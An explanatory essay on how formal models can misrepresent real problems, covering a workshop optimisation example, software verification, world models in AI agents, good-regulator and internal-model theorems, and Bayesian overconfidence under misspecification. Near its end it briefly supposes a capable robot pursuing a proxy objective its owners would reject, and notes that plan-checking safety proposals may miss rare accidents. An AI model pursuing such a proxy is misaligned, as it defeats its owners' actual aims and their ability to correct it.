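# Must a model's representation of a task match the real problem?

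## What does it mean for a formal model to stand for a real problem?

Before a computer can help with a practical question, such as how many nurses a ward needs at night or whether a radar echo comes from a missile, someone must put the question into a form the computer can calculate with. The target problem is the situation in the world, with its real aims and limits. A formal model is the mathematical or logical description that stands in for it, with variables, rules and usually an objective. Formulation means both the work of turning a target problem into a formal model and the model that results. The computer works only on the formal model, so a calculation can be free of error and still give a bad answer to the original question, because the model described a different one.

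The calculation can take several forms. An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the option with the best score on a stated objective. A solver is software that finds the best solution of a formal model and can certify that no other solution in that model is better. A predictor computes what will probably happen next, and a proof checker tests whether each step of an argument follows from earlier ones. These calculations depend on the target problem only through the formal model.

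### A workshop that runs out of wood

Suppose that a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table brings a profit of 30 and takes 2 hours of work and 5 units of wood. A chair brings 20 and takes 1 hour and 4 units of wood. This week the workshop has 40 hours and 100 units of wood, and the owner wants the most profitable plan. Whoever writes the formal model remembers the hours and forgets the wood. With *t* tables and *c* chairs, both whole numbers and neither below zero, it reads:

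maximise 30*t* + 20*c*, subject to 2*t* + *c* ≤ 40.

The solver returns 40 chairs and a profit of 800, with a certificate that this is the best possible. The certificate is short enough to check by hand. For every plan that the formal model allows,

30*t* + 20*c* ≤ 40*t* + 20*c* = 20(2*t* + *c*) ≤ 20 × 40 = 800.

No plan within 40 hours earns more than 800, and 40 chairs earn exactly that.

Forty chairs need 160 units of wood, but the workshop has only 100, enough for 25 chairs. The joiners therefore stop after 25 hours with a profit of 500. When the formal model includes the wood limit, 5*t* + 4*c* ≤ 100, the best plan is 20 tables, which uses all the wood and all the hours and earns 600. The same kind of argument proves that no plan earns more: 30*t* + 20*c* ≤ 30*t* + 24*c* = 6(5*t* + 4*c*) ≤ 600. Leaving out the wood limit costs the owner 100 compared with the best plan, and the week's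 profit is 300 less than the owner expected.

The formal model also ranked the two products in the wrong order. Chairs look better per hour of work, earning 20 to a table's 15. But the workshop is limited by wood, since any plan that fits the wood also fits the hours, and a table earns 6 per unit of wood while a chair earns 5. An owner who trusted the formal model might pay up to 20 for an extra hour of labour, which is worth nothing without more wood.

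The solver certified only that no permitted values of *t* and *c* with 2*t* + *c* ≤ 40 make 30*t* + 20*c* larger than 800, and that 40 chairs reach that figure. This is true despite the shortage of wood. It also implies that the workshop's real profit cannot exceed 800, because every plan the joiners can carry out respects the limit on hours. It does not establish whether the workshop can build 40 chairs, whether chairs are a better use of the week than tables, or whether a week's profit is what the owner ought to pursue.

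This is a silent formulation error, in which the formal model runs without an error and returns an answer but describes the wrong problem. If its writer had also forgotten the limit on hours, the solver would have reported that profit has no upper limit, and someone would have looked for the mistake. With the hours limit in place, the output looks like that of a complete model.

The formal model is also misspecified, which means that it leaves out or misstates something about the target problem, so that no setting of its parameters makes it true. This is a more serious fault than a mistyped number. If someone had mistakenly entered 3 hours for a table, correcting the number would have fixed the formal model, but correcting numbers can't fix the omission of wood, because no number in the model represents it. A straight line fitted to a curved relation is misspecified in the same way, since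 even the slope and intercept that give the smallest error can't make the line match the curve.

### Correct relative to what?

Software has the same gap. Brian Cantwell Smith explained it in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to a meeting of physicians concerned about accidental nuclear war, beginning with an example of a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The rising moon was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not allowed for. The officials who assessed the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed.

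Smith argued that proving the warning program correct would not have helped, because such a proof only compares a program with its specification. A specification describes the behaviour that someone wants from a program, and the program sets out the steps. A proof of correctness establishes that any machine that follows the steps will satisfy the specification. Smith's example is a program to factor a number *C*, with the specification "produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*". The program returns 1 and the number itself every time, so for 14 it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the programmer adds a rule against the number 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification too.

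A specification and its program rest on the same formal model, so anything missing from the model is likely to be missing from both, and a proof that the program meets the specification can still succeed. For this reason Smith wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" and call the result "relative consistency". Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulation is also built from a formal model and tests the program against that model. Smith said nobody had a theory of how a formal model relates to the world. There are now theorems about how closely a model must match the real problem for certain kinds of decision, though they hold under restrictive assumptions.

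Smith's paper put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, and people have since verified far larger ones. But its argument does not depend on program size, and proofs are still useful even if the argument is right. Smith granted that trying to prove a program correct often reveals errors, because it forces people to write down their assumptions. A sound certificate also narrows the search for the cause when a plan fails, because the owner of the workshop need not recheck the arithmetic.

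Mathematicians face a version of this problem when they use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lean mechanically verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, but someone still has to check that the statement is a faithful formalisation, meaning that it has the same meaning as the informal one. "*A* × *B* = *C*" is not a faithful formalisation of "factor *C*", and checking the proof would not reveal this.

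### Where a mismatch can enter

The workshop has one decision to make, but many target problems run over time. A standard formal model for these is the partially observable Markov decision process. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes its parts: the states the world can be in, a rule for how an action changes the state, a rule for what the system observes in each state, and a reward that measures progress on the task. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right, and a formal model can also be wrong in ways that can't be traced to any single part.

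- *A missing variable.* Damp weather slows the glue, and nothing in the workshop's formal model stands for the weather. At Thule the missing variable was the moon.
- *A missing limit.* The wood is one case. The absent rule against 1 in the factoring specification is another.
- *A wrong objective.* The owner wants a business that lasts, and the formal model counts one week's profit. Profit is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the thing they want. Smith imagined a long chain of such replacements: the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, and several contracts later a technician is writing a program to tell two volts from four.
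- *Wrong dynamics.* The quantities are right but the account of how they change is not. On paper every chair takes an hour, while the joiner slows down after the thirtieth. Smith once saw a traffic light turn green for the cross traffic with a tractor only halfway over the junction, because the timing presupposed a faster vehicle.
- *A wrong boundary.* The formal model ends at the workshop door, so a chair earns 20 however many chairs reach the local market in the same week. Or, in Smith's example, a specification requires a refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 degrees, and a customer puts a running toaster inside. The writer described the appliance and left out its use.
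- *A world that changes afterwards.* Suppose the timber merchant used to deliver 160 units of wood a week. The formal model without wood then gave the best plan every week, until the merchant cut the delivery to 100. Nothing in the formal model had changed.

Some of these faults come to light sooner than others. The joiners discover a missing limit on wood as soon as they have none left for the twenty-sixth chair. A wrong objective can go unnoticed for years, because the plan succeeds by the only measure anyone uses. Smith observed that people often learn how good their description was when they act on it, provided that they can sense the result and recover from small mistakes. A system that launches missiles does not allow that kind of recovery.

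### Adequate rather than true

No formal model contains everything about the problem it stands for, and one that did would be no easier to work with than the world itself. The best-known statement of this comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer turned independent scholar, who presented *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics* to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931. Korzybski imagined a map that shows Dresden, Paris and Warsaw in that order, when Dresden actually lies between the other two. A traveller who relied on it would waste effort or come to harm. "A map is not the territory", Korzybski wrote, but he also wrote that a map may have a structure similar to the territory's, and that relations on a correct map then hold on the ground as well. Later popularisers left out this point about structure, which also appears in Korzybski's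 book of 1933. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), an essay by Mapping as Process on the history of the phrase, quotes the book's version, in which a correct map "has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness".

A formal model can leave out details of the real problem and still be useful if it keeps the options in the right order, just as a map can leave out every tree and still guide a traveller if it keeps the cities in order. The workshop's model got the order wrong by ranking chairs above tables.

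The statistician George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong, and added a few years later that some are useful. His example was the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. No real gas obeys it exactly, but engineers still use it. The remark that all models are wrong doesn't, on its own, help anyone tell a harmless error from a ruinous one. Box knew this, and advised scientists not to worry about mice when there are tigers about, meaning that they should focus on serious errors rather than minor ones.

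A formal model can reasonably aim to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for a stated purpose in the respects that matter, though not true in every detail. In the weeks when the merchant delivered 160 units of wood, the formal model without wood was false but adequate for choosing the plan. With 100 units, it is inadequate for that purpose but still adequate for a cruder one. If the owner asks whether this week's work could pay off a debt of 900, the model gives the correct answer, no.

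Whether a formal model is adequate depends on how people use it as well as on what it contains. The model behind the Thule radar was plainly unfit to trigger a counter-attack by itself. The same radar did no damage when sceptical people met to discuss its alarm before deciding whether to launch missiles.

Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory of rational choice under uncertainty its standard form in the 1950s, faced this difficulty in describing decisions. In Savage's theory, a person lists the available acts, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each act in each state. Suppose, for example, that a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The description leaves out everything else in the cook's life. Savage called such a problem a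 "small world" and, as Binmore recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Binmore complains that modern Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities and revise them on evidence, proceed as though the theory fitted every choice.

Savage could give no rule for choosing the small world, and left the choice to judgement and experience. Savage also showed mathematically that a small world can satisfy every axiom of the theory and still yield probabilities that differ from those the same person would hold after taking everything into account. So in decisions, as in programs, internal consistency does not show that a model matches the real problem. Savage thought such a case was unlikely to mislead people, but saw the lack of a workable test as a reason for caution.

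### Two meanings of "world model"

People write formal models, or have a language model write them, and others can then read them and object. An AI system may also hold a description of its surroundings that nobody wrote, which formed during training. Researchers call this a world model, but *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition of the term. It recommends distinguishing systems that use actions to predict future states, and so support decisions, from systems such as video generators, which produce realistic scenes that need not be controllable. Zhu accepts a broad definition, under which any learned representation counts if it captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions.

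The most important distinction for judging what a study has found is between tracking states and predicting how they change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model by tracking alone. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, a camera turns the real living room into an image, and a neural network turns the image into a pattern of internal activity. If some simple function of that activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan, the network contains a world model by this definition. In symbols, let α be the camera, *f*₁ the network's processing up to that point, *g* the simple function that reads the activity, and φ the simplification of the real room to a position on the plan. The definition requires that φ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α, which means that the position read from the network must match the position obtained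 directly from the room.

They add that the network has learned this world model only if no equally simple function could compute the position directly from the image. They also think good performance is not enough to show that a system has a world model. A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, but they think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

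In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, "world model" usually means a simulator, supplied by the designers or learned, that also predicts what an action will do, so the system can try out plans before acting. Li and colleagues leave that ability for later work. A world model in the full sense both tracks the state of a system's surroundings and predicts how it will change. An experimenter who reads the position of every piece on a game board from a network's internal activity has shown that the network tracks the board. Testing whether the network can also predict what a move would do requires a separate experiment.

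## How closely must a formal model match the problem for its decisions to be good?

If the timber merchant delivers 200 units of wood this week, the workshop's formal model can leave out the limit on wood without making its plan worse, because the planned 40 chairs need only 160 units.

Control engineers and AI researchers have tried to say in general how closely a formal model must match the world. Some of their results imply that very little agreement is needed. Others imply that anything that acts well enough must contain an accurate description of its surroundings, whether or not anyone built one in.

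### When little agreement is enough

Suppose a formal model is used to make a single choice between options, and its score for each option is within ε of the option's real value. The top-ranked option is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score can be too high by at most ε and the best option's score too low by at most ε. If the top-ranked option's score leads by more than 2ε, that option really is the best. Both results depend only on the accuracy of the scores, so they hold even if the model gets the mechanism behind the real values entirely wrong.

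In 2020 Grimm and others applied a similar idea to decisions that unfold over many steps, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A planner in this field judges an action by its immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let *v* assign a value to each state. For each state *s* the planner computes

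Σₐ π(*a*|*s*) [*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σₛ′ *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the reward and *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. A formal model is value equivalent to the world, for a chosen set of policies and value assignments, if its own *r* and *p* give the same results in this calculation as the real ones. The probabilities themselves may differ.

Suppose a courier's trip always takes 30 minutes, but the formal model gives it an even chance of taking 20 or 40. The model has the right average, even though it is wrong about every trip. If each extra minute is equally bad, only the average matters, so the model leads to the same decisions as the truth would. But if the company promises delivery within 35 minutes, the model predicts that half the parcels will be late, when none will.

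Grimm and colleagues proved that fewer formal models count as equivalent to the world as the set of policies and value assignments used for the comparison grows, until only the exact description remains. So the fewer purposes a formal model has to serve, the cruder it can be. They saw this principle in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that was trained to predict rewards, values and moves without its internal simulator having to reproduce the board.

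The roboticist Rodney Brooks had gone further in 1991, in *Intelligence without representation*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) summarise his argument in *General agents contain world models*. The world is its own best model, and an agent (any system that chooses actions) can behave intelligently through a loop of sensing and acting, without any explicit internal representation. For example, a robot that turns whenever its bumper touches a wall needs no floor plan, because it can sense the wall directly. Richens and colleagues grant that later systems have largely supported this view, since agents trained without an explicit world model now handle a wide range of tasks. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that research on artificial life has also produced many agents that perform their tasks without any apparent model.

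### The claim that every good regulator is a model

Conant and Ashby (1970) argued the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes under control, such as an airport control tower. Conant and Ashby announced a proof that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two share a structure. They concluded that the brain must model its environment.

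The theorem they proved is weaker. It involves three sets of events: what the system does (*S*), what the regulator does (*R*), and the outcome (*Z*), which *S* and *R* determine together. At an airport, these might be the positions of the aircraft, the tower's instructions, and the landings or near-misses that follow. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of *Z*, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible.

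Conant and Ashby first prove that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome for each event *s*. If its responses to *s* sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another, moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make *Z* more predictable. Several responses may still lead to the same outcome, but if the regulator uses only one of them for each *s*, its response is a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*). Conant and Ashby count the regulator as a model of the system because such a function exists. They admit that other optimal regulators are not models, and call those "unnecessarily complex", so even by their own account their paper's title overstates the result.

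Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that such a function is much less than people usually mean by a "model". People who model something reconstruct its parts from limited information, but the regulator in Conant and Ashby's proof sees the system's state directly and has nothing to reconstruct. The function *h* can also be trivial. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's position because a constant is a function of anything. But it would be odd to call the putter a model of where the hole is. A predictable outcome can also be a bad one, since entropy would be as low as possible if every aircraft under a control tower crashed.

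Wentworth's repair adds a delay and a limit on space. Suppose a doctor examines a patient in the evening and writes a note. In the morning the doctor has only the note, and learns which treatments are available. The note must be as short as possible but still allow the best decision whichever treatments are available. If there is only one possible treatment, the note need only record whether to give it. Now suppose the possible sets of treatments are so varied that, for any two different judgements about the patient's illness, at least one set would lead to different decisions. Wentworth proves that the shortest sufficient note then contains exactly the probabilities the doctor should assign to each illness after the examination. As with value equivalence, the variety of possible decisions makes an accurate description necessary.

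Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that covers every good regulator, including ones that can't see their whole environment. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer decides which combinations of their states count as success, for instance all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the successful combinations include a non-empty set that the pair never leaves once inside it.

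For each state of the agent, this set gives a list of the environment states paired with it. Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can treat the list as the agent's beliefs about what the environment might be doing. When the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, its state changes, and so does the list. The new list always includes every environment state that someone reasoning correctly from the old list and the reading would still consider possible. In this sense every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its list never changes, and it isn't useful to say that it has beliefs about the door. The theorem applies to the doorstop as well as to a detective, whose list changes with each clue, so it can't show that success requires the detective's kind of model.

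*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) measures a regulator's success by compression. If switching the regulator on makes the shortest description of the output Δ bits shorter, then the regulator and the world probably share about Δ bits of information. An explanation of the output in which they share *k* fewer bits is less probable by a factor of roughly 2ᵏ. The regulator is a "model" of the world only in the sense that knowing the regulator would help someone describe the world more briefly.

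### What perfect control requires

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle. Wonham (2018) states it informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*: a good controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track.

Suppose a car on cruise control meets a long hill of constant slope and needs 10 extra units of throttle to hold its speed. If the controller adds 2 units for every kilometre per hour of lost speed, the car settles at 5 kilometres per hour too slow, because only that shortfall produces the 10 units. If it adds 10 units instead of 2, the shortfall drops to 1 but never reaches zero. An integrator instead keeps a running total of the shortfall and sets the throttle from that total. Once the car is back at its set speed, the total stops changing and the throttle stays where the hill requires it.

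At that point the controller receives no further information about the hill, but it keeps producing exactly the output the hill requires. It can do this because the slope is constant and the controller contains a generator of constant signals. On a road that rises and falls in a regular wave, an integrator always leaves some error, and perfect control requires a component that oscillates at the same frequency as the road.

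Wonham generalises this argument. If a controller reacts to the outside world only through errors, and control eventually becomes perfect, there are no more errors and the controller runs by itself. For control to stay perfect while the outside world goes on changing, the controller's own motion must track those changes. Wonham proves that if the whole system also settles down, and different states of the outside world correspond to different states of the controller, then the controller contains a faithful copy of the outside world's dynamics.

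The conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfect". Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, note that the integrator, the usual success story, needs no tuning to the particular constant. For more complicated signals the theory requires an exact replica, which they call unrealistic in practice. They propose asking for less, for example that a controlled pendulum pass through its lowest point at the right moments, whatever it does in between. Many different motions would meet that demand, but there is no theory yet of what a controller needs to meet it. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025), a forum post by a research fellow, adds that the error in real control systems usually becomes small without ever reaching zero, a case the principle does not cover.

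Its notion of a model is also permissive. The same post describes two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each qualifies as a model of the other because anyone can read the state of one from the other, even though smashing the first would leave the second unchanged. Thobani makes a similar point with a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length matches the height of the ground under the wheel. In Thobani's view, a real model makes predictions that represent things in the world and that the agent can use to guide its actions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reach a related result formally, showing that a controller of this kind corresponds to a reasoner whose beliefs keep up with a changing world but never depend on what it observes.

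### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues avoid the problem of trivial models by requiring more of the agent, which must be able to pursue many different goals, each over many steps. They use "world model" in the predictive sense, to mean an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. They prove that an observer can work out such a model from the agent's choices alone.

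The theorem's main assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities don't change over time, and the agent sees the state completely. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the engineer, then raise the alarm", and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives, so that a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine or alerts the engineer. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, its probability of achieving each goal up to depth *n* must be at least 90 per cent of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 40 per cent of the time, this one must achieve it at least 36 per cent of the time.

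The extraction works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability *P*, and an experimenter wants to learn *P* from the robot's choices. The experimenter tells the robot to push the door 10 times and bet on one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. The robot's first action commits it to one outcome. It can't influence the result after that, so its best strategy is to pick the likelier one. The experimenter repeats the question for every *r* from 0 to 10 and notes the value at which the robot switches its bet.

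If *P* is 0.3, the chance of more than 2 openings is 0.62 and the chance of more than 3 is 0.35. A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than *r*" up to *r* = 2 and switches to "at most *r*" at *r* = 3, which suggests that *P* is about 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because a wrong choice at *r* = 2 or *r* = 3 would reduce its chance of success by more than a third. A robot with δ = 0.5 can make either mistake, so it might switch at 2, 3 or 4, and its choices reveal *P* less precisely.

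The assumptions about the environment are what make the bets work. The robot can always get back to the door for another push, the door behaves in the same way each time, and the robot can see whether it has opened. For any action and any pair of states, the estimate P̂ that the experimenter obtains satisfies

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push uses two sub-goals, one for the push and one for its result, and the opening commitment uses one more. Goals of depth *n* therefore allow (*n* − 1)/2 pushes. The bound is the standard error of a frequency observed over that many pushes, divided by √(1 − δ). The experimenter can therefore learn at least about as much from the agent's choices as from pushing the door that many times.

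For an even chance, *P* = 0.5, and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and about 0.07 at depth 101. The bound at depth 11 is almost useless, since the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. Poor performance can still imply good knowledge if the goals are long enough. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate at every depth up to 901 has the same bound of about 0.07.

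Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error in the extracted probabilities was still low and, like the bound, fell in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered deeper goals. The researchers left methods that scale to larger environments for future work.

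Agents that look only one step ahead don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent whose goals all concern the very next state reveals nothing about the size of the probabilities. An agent choosing between two doors should push the one more likely to open, whether the figures are 51 and 50 per cent or 99 and 1, so it only has to know which is higher. The robot that turns at every wall is such an agent, so Brooks can be right about robots like it without contradicting the theorem, which applies to agents with long and varied goals.

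The theorem also contradicts Brooks less directly than it may seem to. It shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults or plans with such a model. The theorem could hold for an agent with no component that an engineer would recognise as a map.

A very capable agent need not know about rare events. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 has an error bound of about 0.005, nearly five times the transition's probability. The agent could behave as though the transition never happened and still meet the standard. To guarantee an error of at most half the probability, it would need to be competent at goals almost 9,000 steps deep.

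### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that see everything and always make the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Agents that choose partly at random reveal less, and the failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that may fail half the time could answer every either-or goal by tossing a coin, and its choices would then contain no information. For an even chance, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 trials (depth 101), the new bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternative sequences each, are enough for the extraction.

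The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Such an agent can still win the bets about the door, because if it moves at random for long enough, it will return to the door and push it as often as the goal requires, whether or not it notices. It only needs to know before it starts which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes points out that this works because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

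If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the true probabilities. In a world where every state looks the same to the agent, every policy produces the same observations, so the agent can meet such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying states. Cifuentes leaves open how much such an agent must know in less extreme cases. This matters because people often judge a system by sensor readings or reports, and being able to produce good readings is weaker evidence of knowledge than being able to bring about intended changes in the world.

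### Competence in which environment?

All these theorems relate an agent to the environment in which it succeeds. Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot in a simulator with dry floors, and it reaches a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101. Its choices then reveal, to within about 0.07, how often its wheels slip on simulated dry floors. If the real warehouse has wet floors in the morning, the theorem sets no limit on the robot's errors there until someone measures its competence there. The framework of Virgo and colleagues explicitly allows an agent to have consistent beliefs about one environment while it operates in another.

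Coping with a change in the environment takes more knowledge than coping with a change of goal. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024), which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Adapting to a new goal does not always require that knowledge. For example, if a barometer's needle drops whenever rain is coming, an agent can plan well for any goal by knowing how often a falling needle and rain occur together, without knowing which causes the other. But if someone jams the needle, an agent that thinks the needle causes the rain will expect the jam to change the weather.

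The theorem of Richens and colleagues also concerns only the dynamics. The experimenter supplies the goals, so the theorem can't show that they are right. A robot might know exactly what each of its actions will do and still pursue a proxy that its owners would reject if they saw the results.

Richens and colleagues hope that their method can make agents safer. Several AI safety proposals would check a system's plans against an accurate predictive model of its environment before it acts, but people may not have such a model for complicated environments. A sufficiently competent agent could supply one, and the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. However, someone checking a plan for danger mostly wants to know about rare accidents, and an agent can ignore those transitions and still be highly competent.

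## Why can a wrong formal model give a confident answer?

Statistical models usually return a probability or a margin of error along with the answer, but that figure rests on the same assumptions as the answer. It measures how well the data separate the options inside the formal model, and it doesn't account for the possibility that all of those options are wrong. So it doesn't show how far the model's scores may be from the real values, which anyone acting on its top-ranked option would want to know.

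Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise probabilities on evidence, makes this easy to see. Someone lists some hypotheses, gives each a starting probability (its prior) and collects data. The revised probability of a hypothesis *h*, called its posterior, is

P(*h* | data) = P(data | *h*) P(*h*) / Σₖ P(data | *k*) P(*k*),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis *k* on the list. The posterior is therefore a share of a total. The shares add up to one however badly every hypothesis on the list predicted the data, so the least bad of them can end up with nearly everything. A hypothesis missing from the list has a prior of zero, and no amount of data can raise it. Doubt about the list, or about whether the whole argument is sound, has to come from outside the calculation.

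### A fair coin that nobody allowed for

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate the problem with a fair coin. An observer considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent of the time, and starts with even odds. Each head is four times as probable under the 80 per cent hypothesis as under the other, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by four. Each tail divides them by four. After *n*₁ heads and *n*₀ tails, the odds are 4 to the power *n*₁ − *n*₀.

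Suppose an observer assumes that a coin lands heads either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, and initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. The coin is actually fair, so both are equally wrong. But a fair coin seldom gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, and each surplus head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 per cent hypothesis by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the observer puts the odds that the coin favours heads at 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to one. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, occurs in about 37 per cent of runs. Even 52 heads and 48 tails give odds of 256 to one, and about three-quarters of runs are at least that uneven.

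More tosses increase the false confidence. The typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so after 10,000 tosses it is about 100, and the odds are a 61-digit number. Another observer who tosses the same coin 10,000 times is just as likely to become equally sure of the opposite conclusion.

Both observers calculated correctly. If all coins were of these two kinds, 55 heads in 100 tosses would be overwhelming evidence for 0.8 over 0.2. The trouble is that the model leaves out a fair coin, under which the observed sequence is about 4.8 million times more probable than under the 0.8 hypothesis. If the observer had given a fair coin a prior probability of one in a thousand, the odds after the same tosses would have been more than 9,000 to one in its favour over the 0.8 hypothesis.

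Biologists have met a similar problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, an editorial in a Royal Society journal, describes how a Bayesian analysis of very large data sets can assign increasingly high probability to an incorrect tree when the candidate trees are nearly equally right or wrong. The editorial reports that using different priors on branch lengths improved the results.

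### Ten readings worth less than two

The coin observer's formal model leaves out the right answer, but a model that includes the right answer can still give the wrong margin of error for its estimate.

Suppose a water company calibrates an instrument once each morning, then takes ten readings of the lead in a reservoir. The readings have a variance of 100. Half of this comes from an error in the morning's calibration, which all ten readings share, and half from errors specific to each reading. Two readings from the same morning therefore have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the ten reduces only the individual errors, so the morning's average has a variance of 50 + 50/10 = 55. An analyst who treats the readings as independent calculates 100/10 = 10.

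The analyst then reports a 95 per cent interval, which is supposed to contain the true level in 95 per cent of such studies. It extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. But the real standard error is about 2.35 (√5.5) times the one the analyst used, so the interval extends only 0.84 real standard errors each way. If the errors are normally distributed, it contains the true level about 60 per cent of the time.

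After four mornings the interval is the average plus or minus 3.1, and after 400 mornings it is plus or minus 0.31. The stated and real variances shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 5.5 and the interval still misses the truth in about 40 per cent of studies. More mornings do improve the estimate, unlike the extra tosses of the coin. The formal model is adequate for estimating the lead level but not for saying how uncertain the estimate is, because it treats ten readings as independent when they give the company only about as much information as 1.8 independent readings would.

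### Where the probabilities settle

When the truth is not on the list, the posterior usually moves towards whichever hypothesis is closest to it in a particular sense. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P**(*x*) is the real probability of an outcome *x*, and *P*ₕ(*x*) is its probability under hypothesis *h*, the divergence is

K(*P**, *P*ₕ) = Σₓ *P**(*x*) log₂ [ *P**(*x*) / *P*ₕ(*x*) ].

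It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as *h* gives lower probabilities to the things that really happen.

A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.15 from the 0.8 hypothesis and 0.55 from the 0.2 hypothesis. The difference, 0.4, is the average number of times the odds in favour of 0.8 double per toss. After 100 tosses those odds are typically about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion to one. The observer ends up certain of the better hypothesis, which is still false. Chance can delay this, since after 50 tosses there is about a one in ten chance that the results fail to favour 0.8. For the fair coin both divergences are 0.32, so the evidence favours neither hypothesis on average, and which one the observer becomes certain of is a matter of chance.

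Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a general result of this kind. The posterior concentrates around the member of the formal model with the smallest divergence from the truth, called the Kullback–Leibler projection of the truth onto the model. This requires that the prior give enough probability to the area around that member and that the formal model not be too complex for the amount of data. The result can be reassuring. For example, they show that an analyst who fits a curve assuming bell-shaped errors can still recover the right curve when the errors have another shape.

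When a model is wrong, its stated uncertainty can be wrong too. A 90 per cent credible set is a range that holds 90 per cent of the posterior probability. Its coverage is the proportion of repeated studies in which such a range contains the target value. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level when the model is misspecified.

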